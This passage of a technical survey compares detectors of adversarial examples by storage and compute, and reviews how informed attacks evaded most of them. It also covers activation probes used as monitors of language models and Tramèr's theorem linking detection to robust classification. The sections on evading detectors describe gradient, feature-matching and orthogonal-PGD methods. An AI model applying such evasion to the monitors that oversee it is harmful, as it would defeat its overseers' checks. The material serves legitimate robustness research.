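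The method saves labelled data in some cases, but little computation. The developer still has to generate attacked images for the new network, and the adapted detector trains for as many epochs as one built from scratch. On SVHN, a detector adapted with 1% of the data scored 90.3%, compared with 82.1% for one trained from scratch on all the data. On STL-10, a set of photographs with fewer labelled examples, a detector adapted with 1% of the data scored 56.4%, compared with 72.7% for one trained from scratch.

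Moving a detector from a ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, gave the largest gain over training from scratch, 85.0% compared with 78.1%. But the adapted detector still needs the old network, so a phone would have to run the ResNet-18 too, which defeats the purpose of choosing a small network. Vashagh and Razavi-Far suggest training a small substitute for the old network, but they haven't tested one.

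### Image features instead of activations

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, don't use the classifier's activations at all. They compute 51 numbers from the image itself:

- nine describe how its detail is distributed between coarse and fine patterns,
- 39 describe the strength and direction of changes in brightness,
- two describe edges and texture,
- one measures how far the image is from a reference set of normal images.

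A small classifier with 1,000 to 30,000 parameters then predicts whether the image has been attacked. One version is a neural network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units and about 5,400 parameters. The detector doesn't need replacing when the image classifier changes, but it can't detect whether an image has fooled that classifier.

With decision trees as the small classifier, the detector classified at least 99.5% of images correctly when trained and tested on the same attack. Half of the test images were clean, so it wrongly rejected at most 1% of the clean ones. Accuracy was lower on unfamiliar attacks. The neural network version trained on Carlini-Wagner images correctly classified only 86.2% of images from DAmageNet, a collection of ready-made adversarial examples. Dropping 14 of the 51 features lowered accuracy by about five percentage points.

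Yang and colleagues also present a theorem that a flat boundary can separate clean images from attacked ones. Their proof constructs a boundary between one image and its attacked copy, which is possible for any two different points. The proof doesn't show that a single boundary works for all images, so the evidence for the method comes from the experiments, where the attacks targeted the image classifier and not the detector.

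### Reading power consumption

A company that buys a device with a licensed model may have no access to the model's activations. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) instead measures the power that a microcontroller draws while it runs the model, on the theory that unusual activations change the power pattern. The owner records power traces for clean inputs in advance and keeps one per class as a template. For each new input, the detector filters the trace, computes its correlation with the template for the predicted class, and rejects the input if the correlation is unusual for that class.

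The detector reads only the last layer, where attacks had the clearest effect. A trace has 5,000 samples and takes up 10 kB, so templates for ten classes need about 100 kB. On the microcontroller, the model takes 0.96 ms per input without the check and 2.6 ms with it. Sending the trace to a second chip takes 12.6 to 871 ms in total, depending on the connection. The detector made 40 errors in 318,400 tests, all missed attacks.

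There are two reasons to doubt that a device would achieve this speed and accuracy together. First, the filter selects a signal at 26.25 MHz, but the microcontroller's internal converter takes only about 5 million samples per second, too few to record that frequency directly. An external converter takes 105 million per second, so the accuracy figures may come from the external setup, while the 2.6 ms delay applies to the internal one. Second, at the internal converter's speed, collecting 5,000 samples takes about as long as running the whole model, not just its last layer.

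The published statistical test doesn't fit the results either. It divides the gap between the new correlation and the clean average by s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the n clean correlations. This formula is for testing an average, not a single new value. With n = 100 and the chosen threshold of 10⁻⁵, it rejects anything more than about 0.47 standard deviations from the average. If clean correlations follow a bell curve, as Paul and Zuzak found, the test would reject over 60% of clean inputs. They report no false rejections, so their software probably uses a different calculation.

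### Probes on language models

Probes use a similar idea and take little enough compute to run on large language models. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations as it processes text. The simplest, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Most of these probes look for harmful or high-stakes text, not for small changes to an ordinary input, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well they would detect adversarial examples. The compute they need is still relevant, because they read activations in the same way.

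*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) compares three probes on Gemma 3 27B, using a test set of harmful and harmless prompts.

| Probe | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5,377 | 86.86 |
| Bilinear (also uses products of activations) | 344,129 | 87.82 |
| Small neural network | 1,382,147 | 88.20 |

The largest probe has 257 times as many parameters as the linear one but scores only 1.3 points higher. In the same comparison, the probes beat separate, far larger language models used as monitors.

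*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) measured the overhead of reading one layer of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. With one input at a time, reading the layer added no measurable delay to a run of about 26 ms. With eight at a time, it added 0.067%. The captured activations took up 4 to 41 MiB, depending on the length of the text. These figures exclude the probe, but a linear probe adds very little.

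False alarms were harder to control than running time. In the same paper, thresholds meant to keep the false alarm rate below 10% gave rates of 2.0%, 8.7% and 18.7% on three test sets. The method set no threshold for a fourth set, which had only 23 harmless examples for calibration. Even with no false alarms among those 23, the true rate could be as high as 12% at 95% confidence.

Probes can also serve as a low-compute first stage. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) places them before language models that judge the text more carefully. A probe reuses activations the monitored model already computes, whereas a separate language model has to process the text again. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that a system of this kind by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues achieved most of the language model's performance with little more compute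 than the probe alone.

### Storage and work compared

The figures for the first seven rows below assume the CIFAR-10 network with ten classes. They cover three layers, with 4,096, 2,048 and 512 activations, unless the row names one layer. Nearest-neighbour search uses 50,000 training images, and the hashing row uses the simple example with 20 tables. The work excludes running the classifier itself.

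| Method | Stored numbers | Work per input |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Neural Rejection, original | 39 million | 39 million squared differences |
| Deep Neural Rejection, learned prototypes | 2.8 million | 2.8 million squared differences |
| Nearest neighbours, full search | 333 million | 333 million multiplications |
| Nearest neighbours, hashing | 333 million, plus hash tables | About 8 million multiplications |
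| Local intrinsic dimensionality, fixed batch of 100 | 0.67 million | 0.67 million squared differences |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 0.27 million | 0.27 million multiplications; the input adjustment adds a backward and a forward pass |
| Mahalanobis, three layers without averaging over positions | 21 million | 21 million multiplications; the input adjustment adds up to three passes each way |
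| GraphRectify, from a ResNet-18 | About 0.45 million, plus 11 million for the old network | One run of the old network and about 0.6 million multiplications |
| FeatureLens | 1,000 to 30,000, plus reference images | 51 image features and a small classifier |
| AdvScan, ten classes | About 50,000 | Filtering and comparing 5,000 power samples |
| Linear probe on Gemma 3 27B | 5,377 | About 5,400 multiplications for each set of activations |

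## Tests against attackers who know about the detector

Most of the high detection rates for these methods come from tests against attackers who didn't know about the detector. Informed attackers do far better. Between 2017 and 2021, three teams re-examined 27 defences, at least 14 of them detectors, and got past all of them.

### What an informed attack must achieve

Suppose a detector rejects any image whose highest class score is below 0.6. An unaware attacker changes a picture of a cat until the undefended network labels it "dog". The detector's scores might be 0.15 for "cat" and 0.45 for "dog", so it rejects the picture. An informed attacker instead looks for a picture within the perturbation budget whose "dog" score is at least 0.6 and higher than its "cat" score.

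An attack designed without knowledge of the detector gets past it only by luck, so testing with one overstates how well the detector works. If the attack fools the network on 1,000 images and the detector rejects 950 of them, the 95% detection rate applies only to the altered images this attack happened to produce. Each of those 950 may have another version, just as close to the original, that fools the network and gets past the detector.

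Sotgiu and colleagues tested Deep Neural Rejection with an attack that raises the score of the highest-scoring wrong class and never targets rejection.

### Ten detectors, all evaded

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge, and evaded all ten. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker was unaware of the detector. Against a white-box attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

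Robustness was measured as the average ℓ2 size of the change to the input that a successful attack needs. A useful detector should make this average much larger than it is for the undefended network.

| Detector | Images | Undefended network | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an extra "adversarial" class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
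| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Network uncertainty | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Metzen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Network uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | About 0.2 | 1.1 |

The detectors in the top two rows caught at least 98% of attacks by an attacker who didn't know about them, but an attacker who did know had to change the input only 10% to 13% more to get past them.

The kernel density score did best on MNIST, where the attacker had to change the images nearly twice as much and people could begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, the score had already failed against attackers who didn't know about it. Keeping the stored examples secret doesn't help much. When Carlini and Wagner gave the defender 95% of the MNIST training data and the attacker only the other 5%, the attack still worked with no extra change to the images.

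The original detector combined a density score with an uncertainty score, but Carlini and Wagner attacked the two separately. Their figures therefore don't show how much an attacker would need to change an input to pass both at once.

Another of the ten detectors summarised the activations at successive layers and rejected an image if it failed the check at any layer. Its designers had reported that the first check caught 80% of attacks without rejecting any clean images. Against a stronger attack that was not designed to evade the detector, the first check caught 56% of attacked CIFAR-10 images and rejected 40% of clean ones. The full series of checks would have rejected 98% of clean images.

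One pixel-based detector succeeded on MNIST for a reason unrelated to adversarial examples. The border pixels of MNIST images are almost always exactly zero, and ordinary attacks make them slightly positive. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the same method found no difference between clean and attacked images.

### Attacks on nearest-neighbour detectors

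Most of Lu and colleagues' high-confidence attacks got past the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, although they weren't designed to evade it. Where the detector caught only 40% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, its area under the ROC curve was still 83%. Lu and colleagues don't report how often it wrongly rejected unattacked images at these detection rates.

For attacks created using a different network, the detection rate alone is misleading. Against one of the strongest of these attacks, the detector caught even fewer images on CIFAR-10 (23%) than on MNIST (31%). But the CIFAR-10 network still labelled most of the altered images correctly, so only about 19% of the altered images both fooled the network and passed the detector, compared with about 68% on MNIST.

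Deep k-Nearest Neighbors is harder to attack with gradients because it counts neighbours. A tiny change to an image usually leaves the count unchanged, so the attacker can't tell which changes would help. Sitawarin and Wagner attacked a smooth approximation of the count instead. On MNIST, with a limit of 0.2 on the change to any pixel, they reduced the detector's accuracy from 98.83% to 17.44%. Papernot and McDaniel's own informed attack left it at 88.91% under the same limit. With a limit of 0.3, Sitawarin and Wagner's attack reduced accuracy to zero.

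These figures leave out rejection, which helps. A credibility threshold of 0.1 would let through 28% of the adversarial examples made with the limit of 0.2, and 43% of those made with 0.3. Accuracy under attack at the larger limit would then be about 57%, though that threshold also rejects many clean digits. Sitawarin and Wagner didn't try to raise credibility, so an attack that did would probably get more images through. When they allowed an ℓ2 change of about 3.4, their attack reduced accuracy to 0.6%, and the average credibility of the successful images rose to 0.38.

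Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, improved on their 2019 attack. They also tested it on a simpler classifier, which copies the label of the single nearest training digit, and the results show how far a weak attack can overstate robustness. An exact method can find the smallest change that fools this classifier. In a test with 3s and 5s, that change averaged 2.48 in ℓ2. The 2019 attack needed an average of 3.43, overstating robustness by 39%, and the 2020 attack needed 2.75, overstating it by 11%.

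The exact method doesn't work for detectors that search for neighbours inside a deep network, so the remaining error for them is unknown. Using the improved attack, Sitawarin and Wagner found that Deep k-Nearest Neighbors and two related defences were no more robust than an adversarially trained network.

### Defences that had already faced informed attacks

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that the share of defences tested against attackers who know how they work rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, almost all of which had been tested this way, and got past every one, finding that most added no robustness.

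The original tests were often too weak because their designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence. In other tests, the attack optimised a quantity that could improve without bringing the attacker closer to success. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no single attack can test every defence, so a detector that withstands a standard set of attacks may still be easy to evade.

One attack worked against many of the detectors. The attacker picks a natural image from another class and alters the input until its activations at some inner layer resemble that image's. In a simple network, each later layer depends only on the one before it. If the match at one layer is close enough, all the later layers also respond as they would to the natural image, and a detector that monitors only those layers finds nothing unusual. Deep Neural Rejection monitors three late layers, so it could be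 vulnerable to an attacker who matches activations at the earliest of the three.

*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) identified another reason why informed attacks fail. Attackers usually combine fooling the classifier and passing the detector into one weighted total. The search can then use most of the budget making an image look extremely normal while the classifier still labels it correctly. The paper's attack works only on whichever goal it hasn't yet met, and tries not to undo its progress on the other.

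They used it on four detectors that no one had yet broken. Two of these, Sperl and colleagues' detector and the honeypot detector, read activations. The honeypot method plants hidden weaknesses in the network during training, then rejects inputs whose activations resemble the response to those weaknesses. Of the other two detectors, one uses the outputs of a pair of classifiers and the other uses statistics of neighbouring pixels. The table gives the share of attacks that produced the wrong label the attacker chose and passed the detector. The threshold rejects 5% of clean images in every column except the last.

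| Detector | Designers' own test | ε = 0.01 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 8/255, half of clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Sperl and colleagues | At most 13% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| Pair of classifiers | At most 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| Pixel statistics | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

Changing the threshold would not have made any of these detectors effective. Even if a service rejected half of its ordinary images, most attacks at the usual perturbation budget would still get through. The attacks on CIFAR-10 took only a few minutes on one GPU, and forcing a particular wrong label is harder than causing any error. For both activation-based detectors, the original designers confirmed that the new adversarial examples worked.

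### When a failed attack means little

Detectors can also appear secure because the attacker's search gets stuck. Gradient-based attacks follow the slope of the detector's scores, and if that slope is close to zero, the search may stop even though adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget. This is called gradient masking, and designers can cause it unintentionally.

RBF kernels are prone to this. At a distance r from a prototype, the kernel's slope has the size

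2γr · exp(−γr²)

| | r = 10 | r = 20 | r = 30 | r = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.01 | 0.074 | 0.0073 | 0.000074 | 0.00000009 |
| γ = 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.016 |

With γ = 0.01, the score's slope at a distance of 40 is about 800,000 times smaller than at 10. An image in the empty space between classes is far from every prototype, so small changes barely affect any of its scores. The detector rejects images in this space, so an attack that enters it can get stuck there.

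When Crecchi and colleagues attacked Deep Neural Rejection with standard projected gradient descent (PGD), the search got stuck in flat regions. They also ran PGD with a variable step size, which can carry the search across these regions. Each cell in the table gives accuracy under standard PGD, then under the variable-step version. Both attacks take the detector into account.

| System | MNIST, ε = 1.5 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.2 | ImageNet10, ε = 1.0 |
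|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 0.25 → 0.20 | 0.38 → 0.42 | 0.24 → 0.23 |
| Neural Rejection | 0.82 → 0.60 | 0.43 → 0.46 | 0.43 → 0.41 |
| Neural Rejection, compressed | 0.84 → 0.59 | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.51 → 0.40 |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 1.00 → 0.71 | 0.95 → 0.53 | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Deep Neural Rejection, compressed | 0.74 → 0.62 | 0.40 → 0.45 | 0.56 → 0.55 |

The original Deep Neural Rejection looks almost completely robust on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but only under standard PGD. Testing with a weak attack can also rank detectors in the wrong order. On MNIST, compressed Neural Rejection beats compressed Deep Neural Rejection by ten points under standard PGD but trails it by three under the stronger attack.

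The kernel widths fit this explanation. On ImageNet10, where Deep Neural Rejection scores nearly the same under both attacks, Crecchi and colleagues used γ = 0.0001 at every monitored layer and 0.1 in the combiner. On the other two datasets, they used narrower kernels, with γ from 0.001 to 0.01 at the layers and 1 in the combiner. This evidence is only suggestive, because distances between activations also differ between the networks.

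Carlini and Wagner had a similar experience with the uncertainty score. Their first informed attack failed because gradient search worked poorly on the score, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. After they changed what the attack optimised, it succeeded 98% of the time.

### Are compressed detectors easier to test?

A smoother detector has gradients that are easier for attackers to follow, which also makes the developer's measurements of its security more reliable. Compression seems to have had this effect on Deep Neural Rejection. The gap between the two attacks shrinks from 29 points to 12 on MNIST, and the original detector's 42-point drop on CIFAR-10 disappears.

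Compression doesn't always make a detector smoother, though. For Neural Rejection, the gap grows slightly on MNIST and from 2 to 11 points on ImageNet10. Training may make some of the learned kernels narrower. A developer should therefore test a compressed detector as thoroughly as the original.

The original detector's flat regions may still slow down an attacker, but they are a poor basis for security because an attacker can build a smooth substitute, attack that, and try the resulting images on the real detector. FADER, the compressed detector, is a natural substitute because Crecchi and colleagues designed it to make nearly the same decisions as the original. A developer could attack FADER and check how many of the resulting images the original accepts. Crecchi and colleagues don't report this test, which could show how much of the original's remaining lead reflects real robustness.

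### The case for using detectors anyway

Sotgiu and colleagues argue that a security test should show how much an attacker must change a picture to break a defence. A defence is good enough if that much change would alter the picture's true content. The kernel density defence comes fairly close to this standard on MNIST.

The result for the uncertainty score on CIFAR-10 is less clear. Carlini and Wagner's successful attacks changed the images by an average of 1.1, more than twice the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so many of them would have exceeded that budget. But people still couldn't see the changes. Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten that wasn't completely broken, and thought randomness was the most promising direction for further work.

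The choice of baseline network also matters. One of the ten defences reduced each image to 25 numbers, which made a simple network nearly three times as hard to attack. But an ordinary convolutional network with no defence was more accurate and harder to attack than the defended one.

Detectors may also be useful against attackers who don't know about them, which is a reasonable argument for using them because many real attackers may be unsophisticated. However, several detectors failed against strong attacks even when the attacker didn't know about them. Detectors also quickly become less useful once an attacker knows what type is in use. In a test on MNIST, attacks designed to fool a copy of Metzen and colleagues' detector, which was trained on separate data from the original, also fooled the original 84% of the time, and 98% of the time with somewhat larger changes to the images.

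Some researchers have suggested adding a detector to an adversarially trained network. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) proposes searching for neighbours among such a network's activations to recover some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. In 2020, Sitawarin and Wagner tested nearest-neighbour defences on adversarially trained networks and found none more robust than adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust, because the designers had trained them with attacks that often failed to find adversarial examples.

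### Training the detector against informed attacks

The developer can also apply adversarial training to the detector. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) describes this as a contest in which the attacker changes images to fool both the classifier and the detector, while the developer adjusts only the detector. The developer can't compute the best attack, so training uses an approximate one, and stronger attacks may still fool the detector.

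In *Learning to Verify*, a paper from November 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far keep the original classifier and add a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of it. They train the verifier to give the correct label to images that fool both the classifier and the current verifier. The system rejects an image if the verifier gives too little support to the classifier's label:

anomaly score = 1 − (verifier's probability for the classifier's label)

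If the classifier labels an image "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 8%, the score is 0.92. Each class has its own threshold, set so that about 5% of clean images fail.

The training attacks also make an image's activations resemble an "activation signature" of the wrong class. A signature contains the typical values of up to 256 activations that best separate genuine members of a class from attacked images misclassified as that class. It works much like a single prototype for the class, but is used only during training.

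The table shows how many successful adversarial examples each detector accepted on CIFAR-10 when the attack had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and targeted that detector.

| Detector | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Verifier with signatures | 57.2% |
| Verifier without signatures | 51.1% |
| Classifier trained on activations | 98.0% |
| Simplified Mahalanobis distance | 100% |
| Classifier's highest probability | 99.4% |

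The verifier does much better than the other detectors because it was trained against informed attacks. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed that training, it accepted 99.8% of adversarial examples. The activation signatures don't explain the advantage, since the verifier caught more attacks without them, although they made it more accurate on clean images. The verifier is essentially a second, adversarially trained classifier, and running it takes about as much computation as running the original classifier.

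The remaining protection is modest. Nearly all the attacks fooled the classifier, so accuracy under attack is about 43%. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison labels 75.28% of attacked images correctly at the same budget without rejecting any, although the networks and attacks differ. Two attacks that weren't used to train the verifier did no better than the one that was. This is limited evidence that the verifier can handle new attacks, because one of the two ends with the same kind of search as the training attack.

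Under an attack with an ℓ2 limit of 3.0, the verifier accepted 95.6% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on SVHN, but only 37.6% on STL-10. Vashagh and Razavi-Far present this as weakness against a different type of change, but the size of the limit may explain part of it. On CIFAR-10, the changes used to train the verifier measured at most about 1.74 in ℓ2, so a limit of 3.0 allows much larger ones. STL-10 pictures have nine times as many pixels, so at full size the training limit is about 5.2 in ℓ2, which is larger than the attack's limit.

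## Why detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them

Experiments like Carlini and Wagner's show that attackers can evade particular detectors. Tramèr proved that one can turn any detector that withstands changes of size ε into a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2 without rejecting any inputs. Robust classification is still unsolved, so a claim of near-perfect detection deserves as much suspicion as a claim of near-perfect classification against changes half as large.

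### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose a detector rejects or mislabels a share a of clean inputs. Tramèr's strict definition of failure also counts inputs that the detector mislabels after some change within ε, which brings the total share of failures to b. The theorem then gives a classifier that mislabels at most a share a of clean inputs, and at most a share b when an attacker can change each input by up to ε/2. The theorem holds for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and any other distance that satisfies the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route).

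The classifier works in three steps:

1. It runs the detector. If the detector accepts the input, the classifier returns the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and returns that one's label.
3. If the detector rejects all of those too, the classifier returns a random label.

Suppose each input is a single number, with a clean cat at 0 and a clean dog at 7. The detector labels anything below 1 "cat" and anything above 6 "dog", and rejects everything from 1 to 6. It withstands changes of up to ε = 6, because an attacker who moves the cat up to 6 or the dog down to 1 only gets a rejection. The classifier should therefore withstand changes of up to 3.

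| Input | How it arose | Range searched | Accepted inputs in that range | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cat moved by 3 | 0 to 6 | Below 1, all "cat" | Cat |
| 4 | Dog moved by 3 | 1 to 7 | Above 6, all "dog" | Dog |
| 3.5 | Either one moved by 3.5 | 0.5 to 6.5 | Some of each | Could be either |

To prove the theorem, suppose the classifier mislabels an input x̂ that lies within ε/2 of a clean input x. There are three ways this can happen:

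- The detector accepted x̂ and mislabelled it.
- The detector rejected x̂, and the search found an accepted input x′ with a wrong label. Since x′ is within ε/2 of x̂, and x̂ is within ε/2 of x, x′ is within ε of x.
- The detector rejected everything within ε/2 of x̂. That range includes x, so the detector rejected the clean input.

In every case the detector fails on x by the strict definition, so the classifier can't fail on more inputs than the detector does.

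Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one, by picking the nearer of the two valid messages. In Tramèr's theorem, clean inputs correspond to the valid messages and the attacker's change to the flipped bits.

The theorem also carries some known limits on classifiers over to detectors. Tsipras and colleagues proved that on certain tasks, any classifier with high clean accuracy must do badly against changes of some size ε. A detector with the same clean accuracy must then do at least as badly against changes of 2ε. (Tramèr's paper prints ε/2 here, but 2ε is what the theorem implies.)

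### From a classifier to a detector

Conversely, a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector that withstands changes of up to ε. The detector searches every point within ε/2 of an input and rejects the input if the classifier labels any of those points differently.

Suppose an attacked input x̂, within ε of a clean input x, passes this check with a wrong label. The classifier must then give that wrong label to every point within ε/2 of x̂, including the midpoint between x̂ and x. The midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier is not robust on x. This argument requires a midpoint, which exists under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 but not under every metric.

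The converse reduces clean accuracy, because the detector rejects every clean input that lies too close to a class boundary. As of April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, labelled 93.68% of clean images correctly and 73.71% of images attacked at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The converse would turn this model into a detector for attacks at 16/255, but it would reject about 20% of all clean images even though the classifier labels them correctly.

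A detector can therefore handle changes about twice as large as a classifier can at similar accuracy. Results for certified defences, whose accuracy comes with a mathematical proof, fit this well. Tramèr compares a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues, which reaches 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 4/255, with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues, which reaches 37% for changes of up to 8/255. When both limits are doubled, the classifier reaches 33% and the detector 32%.

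### Checking published claims

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors, comparing each one's reported accuracy at ε with that of a leading classifier at ε/2. For 12 of them, the reported accuracy implied a classifier far more robust than the best then known. Where a paper gave only error rates, Tramèr subtracted the clean error, the false rejection rate and the share of missed attacks from 100%. For Raghuram and colleagues' detector on CIFAR-10, this gives 100 − 5 − 20 − 19 = 56%. The true figure could be higher, since one image can count towards several errors.

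At least six of the 14 detectors read activations, and all six are among the 12. They are the local intrinsic dimensionality detector, the density and uncertainty detector, the Mahalanobis detector, and the detectors by Raghuram and colleagues, Ma and Liu, and Miller and colleagues.

| Detector | Images | Detector's budget ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Classifier's accuracy at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
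| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | ℓ2, 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | MNIST | ℓ2, 8.9 | At least 74% | 0% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 4.0 | At least 56% | 10% |
| Density and uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.7 | At least 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.9 | At least 75% | 30% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |
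| Ma and Liu | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | At least 96% | 85% |
| Ma and Liu | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 2/255 | At least 68% | 55% |

Raghuram and colleagues' MNIST result can't be a worst-case figure. A budget of 8.9 exceeds the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could usually replace a digit with one from another class. Their test used an informed attack, but evidently a weak one.

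Most of the 14 papers tested only a fixed set of attacks, and Tramèr treats those results as estimates of the worst case. But a paper that reported only that its detector caught three particular attacks did not claim robustness against all attacks. Tramèr's check is therefore better evidence that the papers tested their detectors inadequately than that they made false statements.

The CIFAR-10 baselines come from a 2021 classifier by Rebuffi and colleagues, which reached 79% at 4/255 and 59% at 10/255. RobustBench's 73.71% is for 8/255, so the drop from 79% doesn't mean that classifiers have got worse. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the same model first. The model that scored 75.28% in Bunzel's comparison falls to 73.10% under a stronger attack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% at 8/255 for a model that makes random choices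 as it runs. Tramèr warns that such defences are notoriously hard to test.

The old claims are still not believable despite this progress. Accuracy can't rise as the perturbation budget grows, so a model with 76.63% accuracy at 8/255 has at most 76.63% at 10/255, where the Mahalanobis results imply at least 81%.

Deep Neural Rejection passes the check easily. Its 53% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 implies a classifier with at most 53% accuracy at 0.1, and the 2021 classifier scored 66% at the much larger budget of 0.85. Passing shows only that the 53% figure would be unsurprising if true. The comparison also suggests that adversarial training protects far better than Deep Neural Rejection, though the networks differ.

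### Whether the slow classifier matters

The classifier in the theorem would take far too long to run. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε/2 = 4/255, each of the 3,072 pixel values can take up to nine levels, so there are up to about 10²⁹³¹ images to search. A gradient-based search would be faster but could miss the images the detector accepts, and the guarantee would then no longer hold. A fast, robust detector could therefore exist even if no fast classifier of matching robustness did.

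Tramèr replies that there is no known way to gain robustness by using more computation, because the limit seems to be the amount of training data. Schmidt and colleagues proved that for one artificial task, a more robust classifier needs more training examples however much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained classifiers already get every attacked training image right and make errors only on new images. The classifier in Tramèr's theorem needs no more training data than the detector, and it uses extra computation only when classifying an input. Tramèr presents this as evidence, not proof, and notes that computation is the obstacle in some contrived tasks.

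Later evidence is mixed. The leading model, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained on 300 million synthetic images, which fits the view that more data is needed. But the same paper estimates that even with unlimited data, matching human accuracy of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for its best model. Computation during training therefore matters a great deal. How much the theorem matters in practice depends on whether computation at run time could help as much, which is a separate question.

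The theorem also applies only to worst-case attackers who can change the input by a limited amount. It doesn't rule out a detector that reliably catches attackers who don't know about it. It doesn't cover adversarial patches, such as a printed sticker in the scene, because the usual measure of a patch's size (the number of adjacent pixels it changes) doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

Some later theory drops the perturbation budget. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), the attacker may submit any batch of inputs but has limited computing power. A defence must almost never flag an ordinary batch, and must flag any batch on which the classifier makes many more errors than usual. To win, the attacker needs inputs that cause errors and that the defender can't tell apart from ordinary ones. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) proves that every classification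 task in a setting of this kind has either such a defence or an attack that transfers between models. The proof doesn't establish which of the two applies to photographs.

### Counting the cost of rejections

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* shows what can go wrong when rejecting a slightly changed image carries no penalty. On MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, the method from *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* rejected only 1.82% of clean digits and scored 75.50% by Tramèr's definition. But for 99.30% of digits, it rejected at least one version changed by 0.02 or less. A self-driving car that rejects a barely altered speed-limit sign may need a human to take over, so the paper penalizes rejections more heavily the smaller the change is.

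The paper also proves how much rejection can help in a two-class problem. As in its robustness curve, let a rejection count as an error whenever the change is at most αε. Take any classifier and reject every input within δε of its boundary. The resulting error is at most the original classifier's error at a budget of

ε′ = max(α + δ, 1 − δ) · ε

The best choice is δ = (1 − α)/2, which gives ε′ = (1 + α)ε/2. If rejections count as errors only on clean inputs (α = 0), the budget halves, as in Tramèr's converse. At α = 0.5 it falls by a quarter, and at α = 1 rejection brings no benefit. The paper shows that no better general bound is possible.

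The defence built on this idea, called CPR, approximates the search with ten steps of PGD and rejects an image if its label changes during those steps. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CPR's accuracy under informed attacks was 57.1% at α = 0, compared with 50.0% for similar networks that reject images with low confidence. At α = 0.1, CPR's accuracy was still 57.1%, whereas the confidence-calibrated method's fell from 27.7% to zero.

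CPR searches a radius of only 0.0055, about 18% of ε instead of the ideal half, to avoid rejecting more than about 5% of the clean images it would label correctly. It also adds ten forward and ten backward passes per image, plus a forward pass for the final check, so it is a poor fit for anyone who wants a detector that adds little compute.

### Prototype classifiers with guarantees

For a nearest-prototype classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest prototype, the search takes almost no work. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020), in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, use two distances that the classifier has already computed:

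margin = ½ (distance to the nearest prototype of any other class − distance to the nearest prototype)

Moving the input by r changes its distance to each prototype by at most r, so the label can't change until r reaches the margin. If a system rejects every input with a margin of ε or less, no attack within ε can change the label and still get through. On MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, this rule falsely rejected about 20% of digits. A rival method based on random sampling needed 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image, enough time for the prototype classifier to certify the whole test set.

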